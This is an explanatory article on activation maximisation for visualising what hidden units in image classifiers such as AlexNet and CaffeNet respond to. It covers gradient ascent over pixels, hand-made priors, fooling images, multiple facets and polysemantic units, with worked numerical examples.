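# Activation maximisation and the Plug and Play Generative Network (PPGN) for visualising hidden-layer filters

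## Filters, units and the inputs they prefer

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying artificial neural networks, mostly image classifiers. It searches for an input that makes one chosen part of a network respond strongly, so that a person can look at that input and guess what the part detects. Anh Nguyen and four co-authors introduced a later form of the technique, the Plug and Play Generative Network (PPGN), in 2016. It uses a learned model of what natural images look like and produces many different images for the same part, where earlier forms tended to produce one.

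Such a technique is needed because nothing in the training process records what any one number in a network is for. A trained image classifier holds millions of these numbers, and nobody chose them by hand. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network correctly labels most of its training images.

### From pixels to channels

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. Filters do most of the computation. A filter is a small set of learned weights that a layer applies at every position of its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the corresponding input numbers, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias.

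CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of Stanford course notes, includes a filter with only three weights, [1, 0, −1], and a bias of zero. Sliding it along a row of grey pixels with brightness 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2 gives 0, 7, 7, 0. The filter is a crude edge detector, since its response is zero where the brightness is constant and high where a bright region gives way to a dark one. Reversing the row turns the sevens into minus sevens. Many networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero, so only the bright-to-dark edge produces a response.

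A channel is the map of one filter's responses over all positions. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters, so it produces a stack of channels, and each filter in the next layer takes the whole stack as input. A unit is the single response a researcher wants to study, which can be one filter at one position, a whole channel, or one of the network's final outputs. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. The hidden layers are the layers between the pixels and the final outputs.

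First-layer filters are easy to interpret because their weights apply directly to colours, so we can display them as small images. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues gave activation maximisation its name in their 2009 report, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They point out that the input pattern of a given norm that most excites a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's filter. For the filter [1, 0, −1], this pattern is a light pixel, a mid-grey pixel and a dark pixel.

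Viewing a filter's weights as an image stops being useful after the first layer. A third-layer filter in AlexNet, the network described below, has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights. Each weight multiplies the response of an earlier filter, after a ReLU has set negative values to zero, so an image of the weights shows no recognisable pattern.

The patch of the image that can affect a unit, called its receptive field, also grows with depth. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces the term to neurophysiology. With 2 × 2 filters, a first-layer response depends on four pixels, and a response in a second layer of 2 × 2 filters depends on nine. Pooling layers speed up this growth. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest response in each small window, which shrinks the grid, so one step sideways in a later layer covers more of the original image. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) notes that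 the receptive field limits the size of anything a unit can detect, and what units detect changes as the field grows. In the classifier GoogLeNet, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) finds edges first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

### AlexNet and CaffeNet

Most of the early experiments used AlexNet or a near copy of it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images, to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. A variant won that year's ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. Newer networks overtook AlexNet long ago, but its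 layer names still appear throughout the literature.

| Layer | What it contains | Output grid | Width of receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 | 11 |
| pool1 | largest response in each 3 × 3 window | 27 × 27 | 19 |
| conv2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | 51 |
| pool2 | largest response in each 3 × 3 window | 13 × 13 | 67 |
| conv3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
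| conv4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| conv5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 163 |
| pool5 | largest response in each 3 × 3 window | 6 × 6 | 195 |
| fc6 | 4,096 units | none | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 units | none | whole image |
| fc8 | 1,000 units, one per class | none | whole image |

"Fc" stands for "fully connected". Every unit in such a layer takes input from every number in the previous layer, so the units are not arranged by position in the image. A formula called softmax turns the 1,000 raw class scores from fc8 into probabilities that add up to one. PPGN uses the 4,096 numbers of fc6 as a compact description of an image.

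Each conv1 filter has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights and a bias, and all 3,025 positions in its channel share them. Krizhevsky and his co-authors give the input size as 224 pixels square, but according to CS231n, 11-pixel filters moving four pixels at a time do not fit that width evenly, whereas 227 pixels gives exactly 55 positions. Later work with the network mostly uses 227.

The receptive fields in the table are theoretical. Five of them (pool1, pool2, conv3, conv4 and pool5) appear in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), and those for the other convolutional layers follow from the same arithmetic. The experimenters in that paper also covered small parts of each image in turn, making about 5,000 altered copies per image, and recorded where this changed a unit's activation. The region that mattered was much smaller than the theoretical one, especially in the later layers. *Understanding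 the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) similarly finds, through mathematical analysis, that influence follows a roughly bell-shaped curve across the receptive field, so pixels near the edge have little effect. A conv5 unit with a 163-pixel field may in practice depend on a much smaller region.

CaffeNet is a near copy of AlexNet. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports a top-5 error of 20.1% for CaffeNet and 18.2% for AlexNet, and treats the differences between the two networks as inconsequential. Researchers usually treat findings about one as applying to the other.

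### Recording cells, recording units

The idea of explaining a unit by the images that excite it predates these networks. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in a cat's visual cortex while showing the animal images on a screen. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) start from this experiment in their survey of activation maximisation, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, and use the neuroscientists' term for images that excite a cell, its "preferred stimuli".

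Researchers later recorded stranger cases in human patients, the best known being the "Halle Berry neuron". Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, write that it fired for photographs of the actress's face, photographs of her in costume, and her name in print. These three inputs have almost nothing in common visually, which was an early sign that one unit may have several unlike kinds of preferred image.

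*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) likens a filter repeated across positions to the "simple cells" of the visual cortex, and max pooling to its "complex cells". How far this comparison holds is debatable, but the experimental method carries over either way. It is also far easier to use on a network, because a researcher can record every unit's activation for a million images without placing an electrode.

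It became standard practice to run a large image collection through the network, sort the images by how strongly they activate a unit, and show the top nine. These are the unit's dataset examples. Showing nine is only a convention, and *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) shows the top 48 for a unit that responds to faces.

Dataset examples are useful because each is an image that could occur in use, and they can be diverse. The dataset also contains images that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all, so a researcher can look at the whole range. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) argues for dataset examples over a single optimised image because one image gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the response the same.

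Finding the images that most strongly activate a unit requires a suitable collection to search. This can be a practical problem, because someone examining a network trained elsewhere may not have the training data or know what it was. A more serious problem is that the collection may lack the image that would reveal what a unit responds to, since any collection covers only a tiny fraction of possible images. The results are also hard to summarise. Erhan and colleagues asked how many examples to keep for each unit and how to combine them, but had no good answer. The top nine may all be of one kind even when the unit responds to several.

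A unit's top images can leave it unclear which feature the unit responds to, and more data may never resolve this. In an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a unit's top images all show a bird on a branch, so the unit may be responding to either the bird or the branch. If birds in the collection nearly always sit on branches, a longer list of photographs will not help much.

### Searching for an input

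Erhan and colleagues saw that the restriction to existing images was unnecessary. If the aim is an input that activates a unit strongly, one can search the space of all possible inputs:

x* = arg max a(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the input x, and "arg max" means the x at which a(x) is largest. This is the basic definition of activation maximisation. Erhan and colleagues also require x to have a fixed norm (roughly, a fixed overall strength). Without some such limit, the search could increase a first-layer response indefinitely just by raising the contrast.

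Nobody can try every image. A colour picture 227 pixels square consists of 154,587 numbers. The usual method is therefore gradient ascent. The gradient of a(x) has one entry for each of those numbers, and the entry gives the rate at which the activation would change if that number alone went up slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients in training, produces the entire list in one backward pass through the network. The search then moves the image a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeats:

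xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where ε sets the size of the step. Training uses nearly the same arithmetic with the roles exchanged. In training, the images stay as they are and the weights change. In activation maximisation the weights are frozen and the image changes.

The three-weight filter gives a simple example of the procedure. The three pixels start equally grey, at [0.5, 0.5, 0.5], where the response is 0. The gradient is the filter itself, [1, 0, −1]. With a step of 0.1, the pixels become [0.6, 0.5, 0.4] and the response rises to 0.2. After five steps they are [1.0, 0.5, 0.0], a picture of the edge that the filter detects. The response is then 1.0, the highest possible if brightness must stay between 0 and 1.

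For a unit in a deeper layer, the gradient depends on the current image, so the procedure must recompute it at each step. Erhan and colleagues, who worked with small greyscale images and networks older than AlexNet, began from random pixel values, rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of their dataset, and stopped when the activation had roughly levelled off. This search finds a local maximum near its starting point, and a higher one may exist elsewhere. On networks like AlexNet, the search alone mostly produces noise that strongly activates the unit but that no person can interpret.

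*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal *Distill*, argues that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely tends to accompany the cause. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used a later version of activation maximisation to find images for which a captioning network would output a sentence about a bird sitting on a branch. The search returned branches and trees with no birds, which suggested that the network could produce such a caption without a bird in the image. They confirmed this by erasing the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, after which the network's caption still included a bird.

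The image the search produces depends on the target. For one filter at one position, the gradient is zero outside the receptive field, so a search on a single conv5 unit can change a square of at most 163 pixels a side and leaves the rest of the image as it started. For a whole channel, the search maximises the filter's combined response across all positions (169 in conv5), so the same motif tends to recur across the image. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* were made with this target.

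An output class has no position, but one can maximise either its raw score in fc8, called the logit, or its probability after the softmax. The probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so the image may show little of the class itself. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, choose logits for this reason. The core of the method has hardly changed since 2009, and they apply the same definition and update rule to vision transformers, a newer type of network without stacks of convolutional filters. In place of a channel, they use one entry of the network's internal representation, taken over all patches of the image.

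Pictures of hidden channels are also harder to interpret than pictures of classes, because hidden channels have no names. If the search on the "bell pepper" output produces something green and shiny, a viewer knows what it should show and can judge how well it matches. For a filter in conv4, the viewer has to work out from the picture what the filter detects. The best available check is to compare the picture with dataset examples, but they have the same ambiguities that made the search attractive.

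## Searching over pixels, from noise to hand-made priors

### Digits and small patches, 2009

Erhan and colleagues first tried activation maximisation on two kinds of network that learned without labels. These were deep belief networks and stacks of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore an input after random noise has damaged it. Both kinds had three hidden layers. The team trained separate networks on 2.5 million handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, and on 100,000 patches from natural photographs, each 12 pixels square.

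Fixing the norm still let individual pixels fall below 0 or rise above 1. Erhan and colleagues tried restricting the digit images to that range and got worse results. They did not consider the out-of-range values a problem, because they wanted the equivalent of a filter for the deeper layers, and a filter does not have to be a valid image.

For some third-layer units in the digit networks, the search produced images that Erhan and colleagues called pseudo-digits. In the networks trained on photographic patches, it found striped gratings in the second layer of the belief network, and corners in the second and third layers of the autoencoder stack. Erhan and colleagues also fed each unit's image to other units, and found that the images were mostly specific to the units they came from.

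With the belief network, Erhan and colleagues could also switch one unit on and draw random samples of the inputs that went with it. These samples looked like whole training examples, whereas the search produced pieces of images. The researchers thought the pieces might describe a single unit more accurately, because a sampled digit also depends on all the other units.

Even on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single image for each unit. Erhan and colleagues thought this was because larger images are more complex. Such a patch has 400 pixel values, and an input to AlexNet has nearly 400 times as many.

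### ImageNet classes, 2013

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to ImageNet. Their network resembled AlexNet but had fewer filters. Because it had learned from labels, they knew in advance which output unit stood for which class. They searched for

x* = arg max [ S(x) − λ‖x‖² ]

where S(x) is the class's logit, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the image, and λ sets how heavily the search weighs that sum. This is an L2 penalty. The norm can now vary, but a larger norm has to earn its cost in extra activation. For a linear unit with weights w, the best image is w/2λ, which is proportional to the filter, just as it was with a fixed norm.

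Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted the average training image from every input, so an image of all zeros represented the average ImageNet picture. The penalty therefore pulls the image towards that average rather than black. They started from the zero image and added the average back at the end. They also tried maximising the class probability instead of the logit, but the results were less distinct.

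Viewers could make out dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often repeated within one image. The images were a real advance on the 2009 results, but they did not look like photographs.

### High confidence in unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) hoped to evolve images that people would recognise. Instead, they got images that looked like static or abstract patterns, which the networks classified with near certainty.

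Nguyen and colleagues tested CaffeNet and LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits. Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. It kept the best image found so far for each class and repeatedly made a random change to one of them. If the changed image scored higher for any class, it replaced that class's current image. One version changed individual pixels, while the other produced each image with a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Such networks tend to produce images with symmetry and repetition, and users of the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable objects with them. Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on CaffeNet's class probabilities.

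| Network | How the images arose | Confidence in the target class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | random changes to pixels | median 99.99% after 200 generations |
| LeNet | random changes to pattern-drawing networks | median 99.99% after 200 generations |
| CaffeNet | random changes to pixels | median 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but at least 99% for 45 classes |
| CaffeNet | random changes to pattern-drawing networks | median 88.11% after 5,000 generations |
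| CaffeNet | gradient ascent on pixels | 99.99%, the level at which the search stopped |

For comparison, CaffeNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%. So its confidence did not indicate whether a picture contained an object.

Someone who already knew an image's target class could still often see what had raised the score. The image for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, rather than a complete picture of the object. Some images also transferred between networks, and AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of those evolved for GoogLeNet.

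Retraining only partly solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues gave LeNet an extra class for fooling images and repeated the cycle of evolving and retraining 15 times, but evolution still found new fooling images. On ImageNet, the extra class reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder images in the extra class, apparently because it had learned to spot the drawing style.

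Erhan's group treated a strong response as good evidence that an image shows what a unit detects. On large networks, however, images that are meaningless to people can easily produce a strong response, so the search also needs a criterion that favours images people can interpret.

### Why noise works so well

Much of the explanation is arithmetic. Take a linear unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of all 154,587 numbers in an AlexNet input. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, with some positive and some negative. Now raise each input with a positive weight by one grey level out of 255, and lower each input with a negative weight by one. Every term in the sum goes up by 0.01, so the activation rises by

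154,587 × 0.01 ≈ 1,546

and nobody could see the difference. Changing a single input from its minimum to its maximum would add at most 2.55. Moving every input one grey level in a random direction would typically change the activation by only about 4, since the gains and losses nearly cancel. Random noise is therefore mostly harmless. The gradient is different because it gives the helpful direction for every input at once.

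*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument in general form. Changing each of n inputs by ε raises the activation by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The paper uses this to explain adversarial examples, which are real images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Deep networks are not linear, but ReLUs make them close to linear over small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with an alteration about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Activation maximisation takes many such steps, so the invisible changes build up into visible noise.

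Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the calculation omits the unit's response to ordinary photographs. If larger images have the same kinds of weights and pixel values, the ordinary activation also grows in proportion to n, and a gain of 1,546 may be small beside it. They trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at 28 pixels square and again at 200 pixels square, and the alteration needed to fool it was plainly visible at both sizes. They also constructed two classes of images that differed only in whether the right half was black or white. Changing the classifier's answer required changing the shade of that half, which a person would also see.

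A large number of inputs is not enough by itself, because the effect also depends on how the weights line up with photographs. The 2024 textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that, for a linear classifier, small alterations suffice when the response to the image is far below the norm of the weights. In the example above, suppose a photograph's values lie about 50 grey levels from the average, with no relation to the signs of the weights. The terms then mostly cancel, leaving an activation of around 200, which is much smaller than the effect of the invisible change. If every weight matched the photograph instead, the activation would be about 77,000 and the same change would make little difference.

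Such a mismatch is most likely in fine-grained patterns. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike, so a filter whose weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel barely responds to a photograph, but it responds strongly to noise that alternates in the same pattern. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) suggest a further cause inside the network. On real images, the five first-layer edge filters that detect the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five that detect the finest. The second layer may need larger weights on these weak responses for fine detail to have any influence. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would contain too much fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues call this hypothesis tentative, but it would explain why the noise is so consistently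 fine-grained.

The problem has outlived AlexNet. In 2025 Zhu and Cangelosi still describe high-frequency noise as the usual result of searching over pixels without constraints.

### Penalties and operators

The general remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) that is large for images unlike photographs:

x* = arg max [ a(x) − R(x) ]

In machine learning, adding such a term is called regularisation. R serves as the prior, the part of the search that favours certain kinds of image whatever the unit. Many researchers skip the formula for R and write down an operator r, which takes an image and returns a slightly more regular version of it:

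x := r(x) + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

The penalty and operator forms overlap. The gradient of λ‖x‖² is 2λx, so a step of size ε against the penalty subtracts 2ελx, which is the same as multiplying the image by 1 − 2ελ. Shrinking the image slightly at every step is therefore equivalent to an L2 penalty, and is usually called L2 decay. Operators are more flexible because some useful rules, such as setting unimportant pixels to zero, are not the gradient of any penalty. Yosinski and colleagues apply r after the gradient step. The version above, from the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, does not apply r to the newest gradient step until the next iteration.

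These rules usually reduce activation somewhat. In the fooling-images work, adding L2 decay to gradient ascent lowered average confidence only to 98.6%. With a smaller step size and heavier blurring, many classes never reached 99%, though some images became clearer.

### What each prior removes

L2 decay removes extreme pixel values. Because the penalty squares each value, one pixel at 100 adds as much to it as a hundred pixels at 10, which favours spreading changes over many pixels. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, point out that this amounts to assuming a Gaussian distribution of images, a bell curve around the average for each pixel. This is a very weak assumption about photographs. Shuffling a photograph's pixels at random leaves its norm unchanged, so L2 decay penalises the photograph and the scrambled version equally.

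Gaussian blur reduces fine noise by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which cancels rapid alternations but keeps broad shapes. Blurring takes more computation than decay, and one large blur has nearly the same effect as several small ones, so Yosinski and colleagues blurred only every few steps. But blurring also softens real edges. Google's *Feature Visualization* later targeted the same noise by searching over frequencies instead of pixels.

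Total variation is a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it to this field in 2014, while reconstructing images from a layer's activations. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the sizes of the differences. A row of pixels with brightness 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2 has a total variation of 7, while 9, 2, 9, 2, 9, 2 has 35. A gradual slope from 9 down to 2 also scores 7, so the penalty suppresses noise without favouring soft edges over sharp ones. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* uses it as an operator that, after each gradient step, replaces the current image with a similar one that has less total variation.

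Even a smooth image of moderate contrast can have a cluttered background, because nearly every pixel has at least a slight influence on the unit and the search therefore produces some pattern everywhere. Yosinski and colleagues countered this with two clipping rules, one that sets the faintest pixels to zero and another that zeroes the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring the contributions exactly would take a separate run of the network for each of the 51,529 pixels, so they estimated each contribution by multiplying the pixel's values by their gradients.

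Jitter shifts the image by a random amount before each step, without assessing the image itself. AlexNet's first filters move four pixels at a time, so a pattern of noise that fits their exact positions loses its effect after a shift of one or two pixels, while an eye or a wheel keeps its effect. Google's DeepDream (2015), famous for dreamlike pictures made by exciting all the units of a layer at once, used jitter. Random rotation and rescaling extend the idea, and the survey credits all three with making images clearer.

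None of the rules so far constrains colour, and the images often had lurid colours that photographs lack. Priors based on patch statistics address this. According to the survey, one method from 2015 matches small patches of the image to patches from real photographs, while the DeepDream team fitted a statistical model to real patches and favoured images that scored well under it. Patch priors were the first of these priors to be learned in any detail from data, although only at the scale of a patch.

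Centre bias, from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, is meant to prevent duplicate objects. Ordinary jitter in that work picks a random 227-pixel window from a larger canvas at each step, so copies of the object tend to fill the whole canvas. The centre-biased version has five phases and concentrates its changes near the middle, so that one object forms there before fragments can form elsewhere. A single object often appears in the centre by the end of the third phase, and a further 30 steps confined to the middle sharpen it.

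### Choosing the settings by eye

The priors work best in combination. To decide how much of each to use, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations, looked at the results, and kept four. Their favourite used a very slight decay, a blur every fourth step and no clipping. Another, with strong decay, mild clipping and no blur, gave images full of fine detail. For the same gorilla unit in the same network, the four combinations produced pictures in different styles, some dense with colour and others reduced to sparse outlines.

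So part of what a viewer sees comes from the settings. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes regularisation as a "pre-interpetation" [sic], meaning that someone has decided what a meaningful image looks like before anyone interprets it. This does little harm with a gorilla unit, but settings that make gorillas look right may obscure a hidden filter's real response to fine texture.

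Optimised images could still reveal what hidden filters respond to when dataset examples missed it. Yosinski and colleagues describe a conv5 channel whose top nine dataset images were all dog faces. When they ran a webcam picture through the network, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. Its optimised images partly showed this response, but the top nine did not. Although this is a single case from a set of examples the team chose, an independent check like this is better evidence than a picture that only looks convincing.

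### Fragments instead of objects

By 2016 the texture and colour of the images had improved a great deal, but their overall composition had not. In the survey's example, CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit, most of the hand-made priors produce pieces of shiny green pepper scattered across the frame, with no whole pepper. Centre bias and starting from an average of real images both reduced the scatter, but the results were still far from photorealistic.

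Repetition is expected when the target is a whole channel, but it is more surprising for a class unit, which takes input from the whole image and could in principle respond less to ten half-peppers than to one pepper. In practice, extra pieces seem to strengthen the response. When researchers erased some of the repeated elements from evolved fooling images, the network's confidence often dropped a little.

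Gradient ascent on pixels makes the problem worse. Each pixel changes according to its own entry in the gradient, and the quickest way to raise the activation is usually to strengthen faint fragments already nearby. Suppose half a pepper has formed in each of two corners. To join them, the search would have to erase one half and redraw it beside the other. The intermediate images would contain less pepper and probably have a lower activation, so the search sharpens both halves where they are.

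The priors don't prevent this, because nearly all of them are local. Blur and total variation compare a pixel with its neighbours, and patch statistics cover one small square at a time. Two half-peppers a hundred pixels apart have roughly the same total variation as one whole pepper, and every patch of them can look natural.

A scattered image alone doesn't show that the network learned only the pepper's shiny green skin, because a pixel-by-pixel search would tend to produce one even from a network that knew about whole peppers. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled", the 2014 paper on fooling images, leans towards the skin-only explanation, arguing that such networks learn low- and middle-level features and not the overall structure of objects. Zhu and Cangelosi reason similarly about the repeated ladybirds and butterflies they obtained from MobileNet, a small network.

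Yosinski and colleagues had some evidence to the contrary. A few of their images, including those for beetles, had coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels. Decay and blur cannot produce the layout of a beetle, so that structure must have come from the classifier. They concluded that earlier priors might have been too weak, and suggested learning a better one from data.

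## Why the search returns one or a few images per filter

A better prior may give a whole bell pepper instead of scattered pieces, but a single picture of a green pepper still leaves out much of the variety in the class. ImageNet's photographs of bell peppers include red and yellow peppers, groups of peppers, and peppers cut open, and CaffeNet has to give them all the same label.

Repeating the search from new random noise often produces much the same image. Erhan and colleagues ran it nine times for each unit, and most runs ended with roughly the same pattern and a similar activation. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the input and could easily have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been lucky every time or these units had one dominant peak. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes the same tendency in activation maximisation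 generally.

However, a unit can have several peaks and the search can still return the same one every time.

### A unit with two peaks

Take a unit whose input is a single number x, with the activation

a(x) = the larger of 3 − (x + 2)² and 2.5 − (x − 2)²

The activation has two peaks, one of 3 at x = −2 and one of 2.5 at x = 2. Statisticians call these local peaks modes. We can think of the first as a green pepper and the second as a red one.

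Activation maximisation is defined as finding the x with the highest activation, which here is x = −2. Even a perfect search would therefore omit the second peak and every other point near the first. If an activation of 2 or more counts as a strong response, this unit responds strongly to every x from −3 to −1 and from about 1.29 to 2.71, but the search returns only one of these points.

Real units can also respond to very large sets of inputs. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) shuffled a photograph's colour channels before starting the search and produced six versions in wildly different colours, with pool5 activations that differed by less than 1%. Each class output likewise corresponds to a whole region of fc7 activations. The fc8 scores are a linear function of the fc7 activations, so if two fc7 activation vectors both give "bell pepper"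 the highest score, any weighted average of them does too.

Gradient ascent is also an imperfect search because it never compares one peak with another. At x = −0.3, the slope of a(x) is −3.4, so a step size of 0.1 moves x to −0.64. Each later step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to −2. The two curves cross at x = 0.0625. Starts to the left of that point lead to −2, and starts to the right lead to 2. These two ranges are the peaks' basins of attraction, and small steps without added noise cannot move the search between them.

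Suppose the random starts have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A start must then be more than 3.6 standard deviations above the mean to land in the second basin, which happens about once in 7,000 tries. Nine runs, or even ninety, would almost certainly all end at −2, so a researcher might well conclude that the unit had only one peak.

But the second peak is nearly as high as the first and has the same shape. If we sampled x with probability density proportional to exp(a(x)), which favours inputs with higher activations, about 38% of the samples would come from the second basin. PPGN uses this kind of sampling to get varied images.

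### Why noise images share a basin

Two images of random noise can lie in the same basin even though they differ at almost every pixel, because nearly all the difference is in fine detail. If each pixel value is random between 0 and 1, the average of one colour over a block 20 pixels square is 0.5, give or take about 0.014, so from a distance all such images look the same flat grey. None of them is noticeably closer than the others to a red pepper or a green one, so the search tends to start in a similar direction each time. This argument is rough, and it works better for units that respond to large shapes and colours than for units that respond to fine texture.

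*Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) confirmed that repeated runs miss much of what a unit responds to. It mapped as many as possible of the inputs that strongly activate each unit in VGG-19, an image classifier. Even units in fairly early layers tolerated a wide range of changes that many runs from random noise had not revealed. Some responded just as well when their preferred pattern was slightly bent or stretched, and others when a repeating texture slid sideways. Tolerance to sliding textures was much weaker in ResNet-50, which was trained on the same task but has connections that skip layers.

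Starting the search from very different images does not always give different results, because one basin can contain a wide variety of images. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe searches on a unit in one of CaffeNet's fully connected hidden layers. The searches started from images as different as a white photocopier and a truck, and still produced a yellow dog.

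### How a prior can remove a peak

The prior can make the problem worse. Suppose the prior in the two-peak example favours inputs near −2, with the penalty R(x) = (x + 2)². The search then climbs a(x) − R(x). To the right of the crossing point, this equals −5.5 − 2x², which only falls as x increases. The second peak disappears and every start leads to −2, even though the unit's activation at x = 2 is still 2.5.

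Any prior strong enough to make images look natural has to favour some kinds of image over others, and may unintentionally hide a facet by suppressing a kind of image to which the unit responds strongly. Centre bias, for example, favours a single object in the middle, so it works against a picture of a pile of peppers.

### Several views of one thing, or several things

The distinct kinds of image that activate a unit are its facets, a term from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. CaffeNet's "grocery store" unit responds to shopfronts seen from the car park and to rows of fruit inside. These look nothing alike, but both show a grocery store. In other units the facets are different views of the same object, such as a dog's head facing left or right.

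A polysemantic unit responds to things that seem unrelated. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes such units mainly to superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than it has units.

A single image can mislead in both cases, but in different ways. For a unit with related facets, it suggests too narrow an idea of what the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* discusses a unit whose ordinary optimised image contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. That guess was close enough for a few more images to correct it. The further images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards. The unit mostly responded to fur texture, and its dataset examples included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

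For a polysemantic unit, a single image can be clear and convincing but misleading about the rest of the unit's behaviour. A picture of a cat's face doesn't show that the unit also responds to cars. Anyone who treated the unit as a cat detector would misread its response to photographs of streets with cars in them.

The search may also mix facets, with one region of the image moving towards a red pepper while another moves towards a green one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suspected that this caused some of the odd colours and disconnected fragments in earlier images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found that the search often draws either several facets at once, which makes nonsense, or only one. They suspect that the outcome depends on whether the facets inhibit each other inside the network.

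Averaging the results of several searches does not solve this. Erhan's group had suggested it as one way to summarise a unit with several peaks, along with keeping the best result or showing them all. In the two-peak example, the average of −2 and 2 is 0, where the activation is only −1. Similarly, when the group averaged inputs sampled from its digit network, some of the averages looked like two digits on top of each other.

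Researchers can't always tell whether a unit is polysemantic. One fc6 unit in CaffeNet produced an image resembling a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. Its top 15 dataset images included turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune thought the unit might detect "something underwater" or a true mixture of separate concepts, or that their method might have failed to separate the facets. They tried two other techniques for tracing which parts of an image caused the response, but neither settled the question.

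*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, sets a stricter test for whether a unit is polysemantic. Inputs for two distinct concepts must both activate the unit strongly, and changing those activations must affect the network's behaviour on both concepts. Images can help test the first condition, but testing the second requires intervening in the network.

Goh and colleagues estimated how common such units are in the last convolutional layer of CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with their captions. They inspected 50 units and judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6% not yet interpretable. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is wide, from 64% to 88%. Many of the interpretable units also had very different facets. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings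 of him, and the written word "spider", much like the Halle Berry neuron.

### Why the top nine photographs may not help

The two-peak example also helps to explain why a unit's top nine dataset examples may all be of one kind. No input near the second peak activates the unit above 2.5. If a collection contains nine inputs near the first peak that exceed 2.5, they fill all nine places, even if it also contains a million inputs near the second. The optimised image and the photographs would then show the same facet and omit the other.

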